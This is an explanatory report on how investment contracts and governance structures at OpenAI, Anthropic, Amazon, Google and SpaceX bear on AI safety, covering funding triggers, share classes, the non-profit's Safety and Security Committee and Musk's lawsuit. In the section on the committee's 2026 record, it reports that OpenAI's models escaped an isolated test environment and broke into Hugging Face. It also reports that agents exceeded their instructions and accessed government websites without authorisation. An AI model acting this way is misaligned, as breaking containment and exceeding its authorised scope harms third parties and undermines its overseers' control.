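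A public listing is one of the two triggers for Amazon's equity commitment to OpenAI. The other is a "Mandatory Funding Event", but Amazon redacted the definition in the published letter, *Equity Commitment* (2026). The legible parts do not mention AGI. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), which summarises the letter, describes the second trigger as OpenAI "meeting specified milestones". The press release is vaguer, with Amazon promising the money "when certain conditions are met".

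The AGI condition on Amazon's investment in OpenAI is unconfirmed. It rests on one press report from before the signing, in which The Information described a payment that would start at AGI. If the term exists, OpenAI would have had $35 billion to gain from reaching AGI, and Amazon would have owed the money five business days after OpenAI's notice. On the day the deal was announced, Altman spoke to CNBC about no longer making deals that end at AGI, and GeekWire's *How Amazon’s $50B OpenAI deal actually works* took this as a sign that the Amazon deal has no AGI clause. However, his remark does not rule out a payment that starts at AGI.

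Under the letter, Amazon can buy any part of the remaining shares at any time before a listing, at the price fixed in February. If the shares doubled in value, it could buy $70 billion of stock for $35 billion. Amazon *must* buy only after a Mandatory Funding Event or a notice that OpenAI intends to list. For a listing, it pays four weeks after the notice or five business days after OpenAI publicly files its registration statement, whichever is later. Anyone can check the filing date, so the companies would have little room to dispute when payment is due.

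Even then, Amazon must pay only if several other conditions hold on the day of payment. OpenAI must not be insolvent or have agreed to sell itself. It must have kept its promises to Amazon, and its chief executive or chief financial officer must certify this. Amazon's duty to pay ends on 31 December 2028 or at the end of the collaboration agreement under which OpenAI provides models for Amazon's services, whichever comes first.

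Another condition concerns "Specified Events", whose definition Amazon also blacked out. OpenAI must tell Amazon within two business days of learning that such an event has begun or ended, and Amazon's commitment lapses if an event that began before a listing is still unresolved a year after the listing. Because a Specified Event can end, it is probably something like a lawsuit, an investigation or a dispute with another partner rather than AGI. A government order to stop deploying a model would also fit, though nothing in the text suggests it.

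Amazon could black out these definitions only if they were not material to its own investors. The $35 billion is little more than 1% of Amazon's value of about $2.8 trillion, so a milestone could matter greatly to OpenAI and the public and still be immaterial to Amazon's shareholders. The lack of a visible safety term in this letter is therefore weaker evidence than the lack of one in Anthropic's own filings.

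Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by the end of July, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. Although OpenAI had not listed, the payments are not good evidence that it had met the secret milestone, whether AGI or anything else. *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and $21.3 billion after the end of June. A Mandatory Funding Event would normally have obliged Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once, so the first of these payments was probably voluntary, unless legal limits or a blacked-out phrase in the relevant clause allowed a partial purchase. The second could have been voluntary or mandatory.

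### Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic

Amazon and Google put much of their money into Anthropic through convertible notes. The notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic marketed its shares to the public in November 2026 at $70 to $78. At $70 a share, each dollar lent at the $5.05 conversion price was worth about $14 in stock.

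Amazon and Google accepted stakes in Anthropic made up entirely of Class N shares, which have no votes. According to the amended registration statement, Amazon would own 14.7% of the company after the listing and Google 13.7%. A Class N share becomes an ordinary voting share only when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

Amazon's ownership is also capped at 12%, and Google's at 14.99%. It is unclear how Amazon's 14.7% stake fits with its cap, which may limit only the conversion of notes or use a different count of shares. Amazon would own 23.8% if it converted everything, but Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* quotes the filing as saying that Amazon "has elected not to waive" the cap. The wording implies that Amazon could waive it. If so, the cap does little to protect Anthropic's independence from Amazon, and Amazon's lack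 of votes matters much more.

Competition law gave both investors a reason to accept such limits. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can examine whether a large minority stake gives its owner "material influence" over a company, and its guidance mentions holdings of 15% or more. That may be why Google's cap is 14.99%. In November 2024 the CMA found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. Two months earlier it had dropped its review of Amazon because Anthropic's British business was too small, without deciding whether Amazon had material influence. Both decisions came before the much larger investments of 2026.

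In a January 2025 report on partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, including Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission found that some contracts gave the cloud company rights to be consulted, some control over decisions and a degree of exclusivity. Developers also had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud. A shareholder with no votes may therefore still influence a developer, because it also supplies the developer's computing power.

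### SpaceX's right to "reclaim the compute"

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would take the whole capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* reports that Anthropic was short of computing power because it had planned for tenfold growth and was growing at a rate of 80 times a year, while Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was not using all its chips. Musk wrote on X that he had met Anthropic's senior staff and been impressed. He added that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

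This trigger specifies an event and a consequence but no measure of harm. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would decide what counts as harm and called the arrangement a new supply risk for Anthropic. Musk would also have a conflict of interest, because his company makes Grok, a rival to Claude. Gene Munster, an investor, told Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, that the wording mattered less than "who's running the provision".

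Roytburg found no harm clause in the press release and could not establish whether the contract had one. SpaceX published its prospectus two weeks later. The passage on Anthropic, which Willison (2026) reproduces, covers the monthly fee, the period and a right for either party to terminate, but does not mention harm. Neither do the published descriptions of the later versions. SpaceX has not published the contract itself, so the only known evidence for the clause is Musk's post.

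The termination right is much better documented, although accounts of it changed several times. CNA's *Musk says SpaceX did not commit to long-term Colossus lease with Anthropic* reports Musk's description of it. The newsletter article *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' filings.

| Account of the terms | Monthly fee | When either side may give 90 days' notice |
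|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's prospectus, 20 May | $1.25 billion through May 2029 | At any time, as far as the text shows |
| Musk on X, 28 May | Not stated | After 180 days |
| SpaceX's amended prospectus, June | $1.25 billion through May 2029 | After the first three months |
| Anthropic's registration statement, October | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity | After January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

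Musk's version and the June version agree if his 180 days include the notice period, since three months plus 90 days is about 180 days. Musk gave a commercial reason for wanting an exit, saying that SpaceX had asked for the short term and "might need it back at some point" if computing power became scarce.

Suppose SpaceX decides on 1 April 2027 that Claude has harmed humanity. If it relied on a harm clause, it would have to show what Claude did, that this counted as harm to humanity, and perhaps that Claude rather than a user was responsible. If a court disagreed, SpaceX would have broken a contract worth billions of dollars a month. It could instead give notice under its ordinary termination right, without mentioning harm, and have its chips back on 30 June. SpaceX told the SEC that either party could exercise this right "without adverse contractual consequences". A party with this right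 hardly needs a safety trigger, because it can act on a concern it cannot prove.

A harm clause could still let SpaceX end the contract immediately, whereas 90 days is a long time to keep supplying a system that is doing serious damage. It could also apply during the months when neither party may give notice. The October amendments lengthened that period by moving the first possible notice from about August 2026 to January 2027. If the contract has no harm clause and Anthropic's AI causes serious harm before then, SpaceX would apparently have to rely on general contract law to get out.

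SpaceX's contract with Google shows how drafters can protect a party that cannot yet terminate at will. Google agreed in June to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October for about 110,000 chips. According to Cape Fear Advisors in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, Google cannot give 90 days' notice until after 31 December. For the months before that, the companies agreed that Google could terminate, or take fewer chips at a lower fee, if SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by 30 September and did not catch up within a month. This trigger specifies a number, a date, a grace period and a choice of consequences, none of which appears in Musk's post.

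The free exit also helped SpaceX keep the Anthropic contract secret. Companies must file even an ordinary commercial contract if their business depends substantially on it. When the SEC's staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreement, SpaceX answered that it could easily find other users for the chips and that the 90-day exit was inconsistent with substantial dependence. The free exit therefore made a safety trigger less necessary, while making it harder for outsiders to find out whether the contract contains one.

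If SpaceX reclaimed the chips, Claude would stay available, because Anthropic also uses Amazon's and Google's clouds and could move its most important work there, probably with some disruption. SpaceX can stop taking part in something it considers harmful and can slow Anthropic down, but it can't force Anthropic to withdraw a model.

### Whether the terms favour growth over safety

If Anthropic held back its next model for six months because tests had revealed a danger, and its revenue suffered, it might not receive some of Google's further funding, which depends on revenue targets. Amazon's further funding depends on computing capacity, which Anthropic would have less reason to add. If the shortfall also breached the revenue conditions in the Broadcom agreement, Anthropic would pay 13% rather than 9% on any notes it issued during the breach, an extra $400 million a year on $10 billion of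 notes. No published term makes an exception for a pause on safety grounds, so the losses would be the same as if customers had preferred another company's product.

To this extent, the claim that financing terms favour growth over safety is right, even if no investor intended it. Anthropic's commitments add to the pressure. International Business Times' *'Misanthropic and Evil'* puts them at about $900.9 billion in the company's amended filing of 10 November, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Commitments that Anthropic can cancel add less pressure. From April 2027, it could leave both SpaceX agreements in about three months, for example after stopping a big training run. The plain exit right may therefore help a cautious developer more than the harm clause would. Lenders could also reward caution directly, as proposals for safety-linked loans suggest, but no known loan to an AI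 company does this.

The terms on control, by contrast, allow Anthropic to put safety first. Amazon and Google hold more than a quarter of the company but have no vote to oppose a costly delay. The founders and the company's trust hold most of the power. According to a draft filing reported by Reuters, Anthropic warned buyers of its shares that this structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. Investors still bought about $81.3 billion of shares on these terms, though they may have done so because they thought Anthropic would rarely make such decisions.

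Some investors may also protect safety without putting conditions in a contract. They can question a developer before investing, complain in private, or refuse to join the next funding round. This informal pressure doesn't require a definition of danger, and it can change as the technology does. Musk's account of his meetings with Anthropic is an example, if taken at face value. But he had called the company "evil" three months earlier, and he had idle chips and a stock market listing of his own to prepare for, so it is hard to know how bad an impression would have made him turn down the money.

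Reputation is also a mixed incentive. Asianet Newsable estimates that each $1 increase in Anthropic's share price is worth about $1.9 billion to Amazon. Amazon therefore has a strong reason to prevent a scandal that would drive customers away, but an equally strong reason to dislike a long delay. It has little financial reason to worry about harms that never affect the share price.

Confidential side letters could contain safety covenants that the public does not know about. A side letter is a separate agreement that gives one investor terms the main contract does not contain. Amazon and OpenAI signed one, an unpublished "Investment Letter", on the same day as the $35 billion commitment. Amazon had to pay only if OpenAI complied with the letter in all material respects. If OpenAI promised in the letter to test its models before release, a serious breach would have allowed Amazon to withhold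 whatever it had not yet paid.

There is no evidence of such a promise, and investors use side letters mostly for matters like access to information and limits on reselling shares. A side letter could even work against safety, for example by promising an investor early access to new models. The published letter between Amazon and OpenAI lists the documents that make up their entire agreement on the investment, so an earlier spoken promise about safety would be very hard to enforce. Nobody else can enforce the letter, and the two companies can amend or waive any part of it in writing.

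## Non-profit control of OpenAI

In 2019 nobody could say which AI systems would be too dangerous to sell, so OpenAI left the decision to a charity. *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, a 1992 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, describes much the same approach for an investor and an entrepreneur. When neither can describe in advance the events that will matter most, they can agree on who will decide once those events arrive.

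### Control in place of terms

Suppose an investor puts $100 million into a laboratory whose founder has no money of her own but cares whether its models hurt people. Later, whoever controls the laboratory can release a new model, which earns the investor $200 million, or hold it back and keep selling older products, which earns him $50 million. The founder loses nothing if a safe model is released, but the release of a dangerous one is as bad for her as losing $300 million.

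An investor in control releases the model whether or not it is dangerous. Holding back a dangerous model would lose him $150 million, which the founder would be willing to pay him but doesn't have. A founder in control releases a safe model and holds back a dangerous one. The investor could offer her up to $150 million to release the dangerous model, but she would want twice that. Founder control therefore gives the better result in both cases, and the contract doesn't have to define "dangerous". The investor will accept founder control if he thinks a dangerous model is unlikely enough. If he puts the chance at one in three, he expects to earn $150 million. Above two in three, he expects to get back less than he paid and doesn't invest.

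Aghion and Bolton showed that it can be best for the entrepreneur to keep control until a public signal that tends to accompany bad times appears, and for the investor to take control then. A loan covenant works roughly like this, with a debt ratio or a missed payment as the signal.

Aghion and Bolton's argument assumes that the parties will recognise danger when they see it, even though they can't define it beforehand, and that the founder cares about something besides money. OpenAI fits those assumptions fairly well. But the argument also assumes that the investor pays once, at the start, and that whoever has control can carry out the decision. OpenAI has needed new money almost every year, and its work depends on researchers whom any rival would hire.

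In the example, suppose the laboratory needs another $100 million next year, and the investor refuses to provide it unless the laboratory releases the dangerous model. If the founder thinks bankruptcy would be as bad as losing $400 million, perhaps because a less careful rival would take her laboratory's place, she will release the model and accept the smaller loss. The investor then gets the decision he wanted, even though the founder still has every right the contract gave her.

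Aghion and Bolton also count only the gains and losses of the founder and the investor. Third parties whom an AI model would harm matter only as far as the founder cares about them. If releasing a dangerous model were worth an extra $400 million to the investor, he could buy the founder's consent, and their analysis would treat this as efficient. Microsoft and OpenAI bargained over the AGI clause in much this way. To protect third parties, a drafter would want to give the decision to someone who must represent them and may not sell consent. In theory, a charity comes close to meeting these requirements.

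### The 2019 structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit corporation. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit company that could sell stakes to investors, and the non-profit kept control of it. Investors received a claim on profits but no right to elect directors. According to OpenAI's announcement, only a minority of the non-profit's directors could hold stakes in the company at a time, and those with stakes could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

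OpenAI also capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the non-profit. It expected lower caps for later rounds. The cap did little to reduce the conflict while returns were below it, because investors still gained from additional profit. It mattered mainly in deciding who would receive the enormous profits that AGI might bring.

The operating agreement between the company and its investors went further. Under its main passage, which OpenAI displayed on its website, the company's duties to its mission and to the principles of the OpenAI Charter "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Investors also accepted that the company might never make a profit and could put all of its cash into research. Shareholders of an ordinary company can argue in court that its directors neglected their interests, but OpenAI's investors largely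 gave up that argument by signing the agreement.

Building AGI was also secondary to the mission. *An Open Letter*, Not For Private Gain's public appeal of April 2025 against OpenAI's restructuring, quotes Greg Brockman as saying that the true mission was "for AGI to go well for humanity", whoever built it. The non-profit's directors could therefore have withdrawn OpenAI's best-selling product on safety grounds without owing its investors anything. Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, which was consistent with putting the mission first.

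### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 four of the non-profit's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no example. Within three days Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and exclusive cloud supplier, had offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them stood to lose money if a planned sale of staff shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion fell through. By 22 November OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

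Legally, the structure worked as its drafters intended. Investors could not vote to reinstate Altman. Reuters reported that some were considering a lawsuit, but the directors lost control because little would have been left of the company without its staff, not because of a court ruling. Employees can usually resign without breaching a contract, and Microsoft was free to offer them jobs. Because the board had formal control, it still won some concessions, as Altman at first returned without a board seat and accepted an outside investigation.

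The episode is weaker evidence of how the board would have fared in a dispute over safety, because the directors had not tried to block a model. The law firm WilmerHale investigated and found that they had acted within their discretion and that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, according to OpenAI's summary of March 2024. Employees might have backed directors who could show them an alarming test result, but those directors would still have faced the same threat of resignations, with the same supplier ready to hire the staff.

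The dismissal and return started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. They also led to complaints that the non-profit was no longer acting as a charity. In January 2024 Public Citizen (2024), a consumer advocacy group, urged California's attorney general to investigate whether he should seek the non-profit's dissolution.

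### The terms of the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's first plan, published in December 2024, would have ended the non-profit's control, leaving it with a stake in the business and a staff for charitable projects. In May 2025, after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. It still dropped the profit cap, explaining that the cap had made sense when one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world of many AGI companies.

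The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, in time for the investors' deadline. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The stake was then worth about $130 billion.

The main terms are in public documents. The company's certificate of incorporation sets out its mission, its directors' duties and the rights of each class of shares. The California Department of Justice's (2025) memorandum of understanding with the non-profit repeats parts of the certificate and adds promises to the state. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, secured nearly the same promises in return for a statement of no objection, and *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists the main ones.

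| Decision | Who makes it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the company's directors | The non-profit's board alone | Lasts while the non-profit holds its Class N shares |
| Removing the company's directors | The non-profit's board, or shareholders by a two-thirds vote | Shareholders can remove at most a third of the board in twelve months |
| Changing the company's mission, selling its material assets, or creating other shares that can elect directors | The company, with the non-profit's written approval | Lasts while the non-profit holds its Class N shares |
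| Giving up the Class N shares | The non-profit's board | None stated |
| Halting the release of a model | The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee | None stated |

(Anthropic has Class N shares too, but those carry no votes.)

The California memorandum describes the non-profit's power to appoint directors as "sole", but not its power to remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points to the reason, which is that the certificate also lets shareholders remove directors. That right would be hard to use. Removal requires two-thirds of the total vote, so if the non-profit voted 26% of the shares against it, the other shareholders would need about 90% of their own votes in favor. They also couldn't choose the replacement. But directors may still behave differently because they know investors could remove them.

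Like the directors of any public benefit corporation, OpenAI's directors balance profit against the public purpose. On "safety and security issues", however, they may consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests. Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's list defines the term. Releasing a model that might help someone build a weapon is clearly such an issue. Lobbying against a safety law may not be, and Not For Private Gain criticizes the duty for not explicitly covering it. In practice, the directors would usually be the first to judge whether a decision involves a safety and security issue.

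Even on a safety issue, a director can still consider money as a means to the mission. She could argue in good faith that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, that staying ahead takes revenue, and that the mission therefore favours releasing a risky model. The duty forbids her to release it to enrich shareholders, but a court would find it very hard to tell which reason she had acted on.

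### What the Safety and Security Committee may stop

The committee consists of directors of the non-profit. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, does not sit on the company's board but may attend all of its meetings and receives the same information as its members.

The committee's clearest power is over releases. It can require "mitigation measures" from OpenAI, up to and including halting the release of a model or AI system, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee doesn't have to show that a model has exceeded any risk threshold, so nobody had to agree on how to measure danger. This is the kind of control right that Aghion and Bolton described.

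The committee's power over training is less certain than its power over releases. Under the California memorandum, the committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and OpenAI promised a contract between the non-profit and the company giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. That right would seem to cover starting to train a dangerous model. But the strongest measure the memorandum names is halting a release, and a lawyer for the company could argue that the words "up to and including" make this the limit of the committee's power.

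The promised contract might settle the question, but OpenAI has not published it, though it had to give it to California's attorney general. The non-profit board's resolution of 15 September 2024, which defines the committee's authority, is also unpublished. The difference between release and training matters because a model can do serious harm while its developer is still testing it.

### The committee's record in 2026

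In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) used OpenAI's own account to list the decisions that came before the break-in. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the tests three days later. It is not public whether anyone told the committee about any of this at the time. OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing its investigation.

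The committee has used its powers on other occasions. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay of a model, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that it had met no resistance. OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the committee made the two formal requests, and they may date from before the restructuring.

OpenAI paused part of its training in August, after the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that it paused training of its most advanced models again in late September, when it disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra for now. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within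 its authorised scope. Neither Beaumont nor CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* mentions the committee.

No public evidence shows that the committee ordered the pauses or the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. It may have influenced these decisions in private, since Kolter's testimony suggests that it often slows a release just by asking questions. OpenAI's managers may also have had enough reason of their own, including the risk of another public failure before a stock market listing. The decisions show that OpenAI will sometimes delay a product even when the delay hurts the company, but they don't show whether the committee would prevail over managers who disagreed with it.

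The committee's biggest handicap may be that it lacks information. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole argued that a superior who knows much less than her subordinates tends to approve whatever they propose, even if she has the formal power to refuse. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the non-profit employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although it had hired staff for its grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the non-profit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Kolter's right to the company board's information helps only with matters that reach the board, and OpenAI itself took about a week to realise that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

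### Who can enforce the terms

The attorneys general have the strongest claim. Delaware's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which the Delaware Department of Justice notes are "all of humanity" in OpenAI's case. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware but does most of its work in California, and a petition published by the San Francisco Foundation cites precedents under which California's attorney general can protect the assets of such a charity. The memorandum makes this easier, because OpenAI agreed that the state court in San Francisco will resolve disputes and that neither party can end the agreement alone.

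California's attorney general receives at least 21 days' written notice before the non-profit consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of the company;
- a change to the company's mission;
- an amendment to the charter that would end the non-profit's sole right to appoint directors or otherwise materially reduce the rights of its Class N shares;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

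Delaware's attorney general receives the same notice, except about the headquarters. In California, the 21 days start only once the notice contains all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts to review it at the non-profit's expense. OpenAI must also notify him before any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't specify how many days before.

The right to notice does not allow an attorney general to veto a change of control. An attorney general who opposed one would have to persuade OpenAI or a court within three weeks, or try to undo the transaction afterwards. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. The events that require notice all concern the company's structure and location, and do not include the release of a model, a large training run or an accident. For those, California's attorney general depends on quarterly meetings with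 senior managers, twice-yearly meetings with some of the non-profit's directors, and his general powers to investigate charities.

The non-profit's directors could also go to court. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the Supreme Court of California allowed a minority of a charity's trustees to sue the majority. Such a lawsuit would be awkward at OpenAI because, in September 2026, every director of the non-profit except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so most of them would be accusing a board they belonged to. OpenAI had promised that within a year of the restructuring at least one more director would serve only the non-profit, but it had not yet named anyone.

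Shareholders can sue the directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation for failing to balance profit and purpose only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion in March 2026, 2% came to about $17 billion. Few shareholders with that much invested in OpenAI would sue it for being too reckless, unless they feared for their investment. If OpenAI listed its shares, the threshold would fall to $2 million.

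Donors usually have no right to supervise a charity unless they attached conditions to their gift. Elon Musk tried to show that his donations to OpenAI came with such conditions.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, claiming that they had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves at his expense. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He asked for $150 billion and Altman's removal. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that he also sought to reverse the 2025 restructuring. According to SAN's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*, OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a non-profit forever and that Musk knew this.

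Musk lost because he sued too late. He had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two years to sue for unjust enrichment, so he could not rely on harm from before August 2021 for the first claim or August 2022 for the second, according to the dates in International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Nine jurors reached this finding unanimously on 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation. Their verdict was only advisory, because American judges decide claims of this kind themselves, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it.

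The jurors found the claims late, so under the instructions on the verdict form they did not consider whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026) explains. Two law professors, Daniel Hemel and John Coates, had testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit company and that it had created great value for the non-profit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, but no court has said whether they were right.

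Musk announced that he would appeal, but the rest of the case is unfinished, so he first needs a separate final judgment on the claims he lost. He applied for one on 19 May. According to Mondaq, whose account runs to August 2026, the judge had not granted it and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. (The appeal that International Business Times reports belongs to a separate case about trade secrets.)

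The remaining claims concern competition. Musk and his company xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals by restricting OpenAI's investors from funding them and by making Microsoft's licence and its supply of computing power exclusive. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubts about these claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI. OpenAI has brought its own claims against Musk and xAI. In July the judge appointed R. David Proctor as mediator to seek a settlement of the whole dispute.

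The verdict does not bind the attorneys general, and time limits constrain them less. California's attorney general has ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust. He agreed not to object to the 2025 restructuring, but only on the assumption that OpenAI had given him accurate information and would keep its promises.

### Lost control or firmer duties

Critics of the restructuring argue that the non-profit gave up most of its authority and can make little practical use of the rest. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control "is illusory", because he saw no sign that the charity had ever made the business follow its values. Kolter's later testimony about two formal delays weakens that claim only slightly while the details remain secret. The critics' legal argument is stronger. Until 2025 the non-profit could direct any company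 decision, and the mission came before profit in all of them, but the mission now has that priority only on safety and security issues.

Besides its 26% stake, the non-profit received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain also warns that this incentive could bias the committee towards speed. The committee's members do not receive the shares themselves, but they govern a charity whose future budget depends on the company's growth. Some of them may sincerely believe that a bigger budget would do more good than delaying a model.

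The attorneys general defend the outcome as an improvement. Jennings said OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security", and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office had won concessions to ensure that charitable assets serve their purpose. Even Not For Private Gain, which called the new structure a significant downgrade, thought it might produce more oversight in practice. An attorney general previously had to show that directors had breached their general duties, but can now check whether OpenAI has held a meeting, published a yearly report or appointed a director by a certain date.

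The comparison with the old structure also overstates the power the non-profit had before. Its directors had nearly unlimited authority in November 2023, but when they dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, he was reinstated within a week. The dismissal failed because OpenAI depended on its staff, its suppliers and its investors' money, and the new terms do not change that. They do give a larger role to the attorneys general, who do not depend on any of these.

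Even the attorneys general are not wholly independent of OpenAI. The California memorandum opens with several passages about the thousands of people OpenAI employs and the more than $1 billion a year it contributes to the state's economy. OpenAI's first promise is to keep its headquarters in California. Attorney General Bonta might hesitate to be strict with an employer that could leave, although OpenAI would have to give him 21 days' notice.

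A stock market listing could force the parties to revisit these terms. OpenAI's finance chief has told employees to expect one in 2027 or sooner, and new shareholders might want a vote on directors, which only the Class N shares now carry. Creating other shares that can elect directors would require the non-profit's written approval, and weakening its sole right to appoint them would also require notice to both attorneys general. Changes to the committee's approval right would be harder to track because that right is in the unpublished contract. California's attorney general must receive any material amendment to the contract, but OpenAI has not publicly confirmed that the right will survive a listing.

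## Anthropic's trust and share classes

No charity controls Anthropic. Its founders, who all came from OpenAI, gave a trust the right to choose most of the company's directors, and in 2026 they gave themselves a majority of the votes on most other matters. After OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He said it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

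Anthropic filed its registration statement publicly on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. Investors in the offering paid $83 a share. The first trade was at $111.50, according to the headline of The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

### The trustees and the directors they elect

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who comes from global health; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Stubbs joined in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Shareholders have no part in choosing trustees. The existing trustees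 choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*.

The trust holds one Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. It gained these seats in stages. Anthropic explained on its web page about the trust in 2023 that the seats would depend on time and funding milestones, and that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years in any case. AI Lab Watch quotes one of the funding milestones from the charter in force before the listing. The time for this milestone was counted from the date when Anthropic's board determined that the company had achieved "$6 billion in Total Funds Raised".

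This trigger was well designed. The sitting directors had to declare an event that would end their majority, but they could hardly have denied that it had happened, because anyone with the company's accounts could add up the money it had raised.

The trust was slow to use its right to choose a majority of the board. TIME reported in 2024 that Anthropic had raised $7 billion in the previous year alone, yet the trust's directors became a majority only on 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. R&D World's *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026) notes that Anthropic had publicly credited the trust with three directors: Narasimhan, Reed Hastings of Netflix and Jay Kreps of the software company Confluent. A majority of the seven-member board requires a fourth, whom Anthropic had not named. The fourth is most likely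 Chris Liddell, a former White House official, since the other three directors are two founders and an investor.

A supermajority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' agreement, under what Anthropic calls "failsafe" provisions in a passage quoted by AI Lab Watch. Anthropic wrote on its web page that the required supermajority would grow as the trust gained power. The newsletter thezvi concludes from the registration statement that, after the listing, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

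### Five classes of shares

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters, including the other three directors | No |
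| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few special matters | No |

The Class F share gives the founders 50.1% of the vote no matter how many Class A shares Anthropic issues, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains from the final prospectus. The founders also own Class A shares, which after the offering give each of them another 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That adds 11.2% for the seven of them, so together they control about 61% when they agree. They don't have to vote their own shares the way Founder LLC votes.

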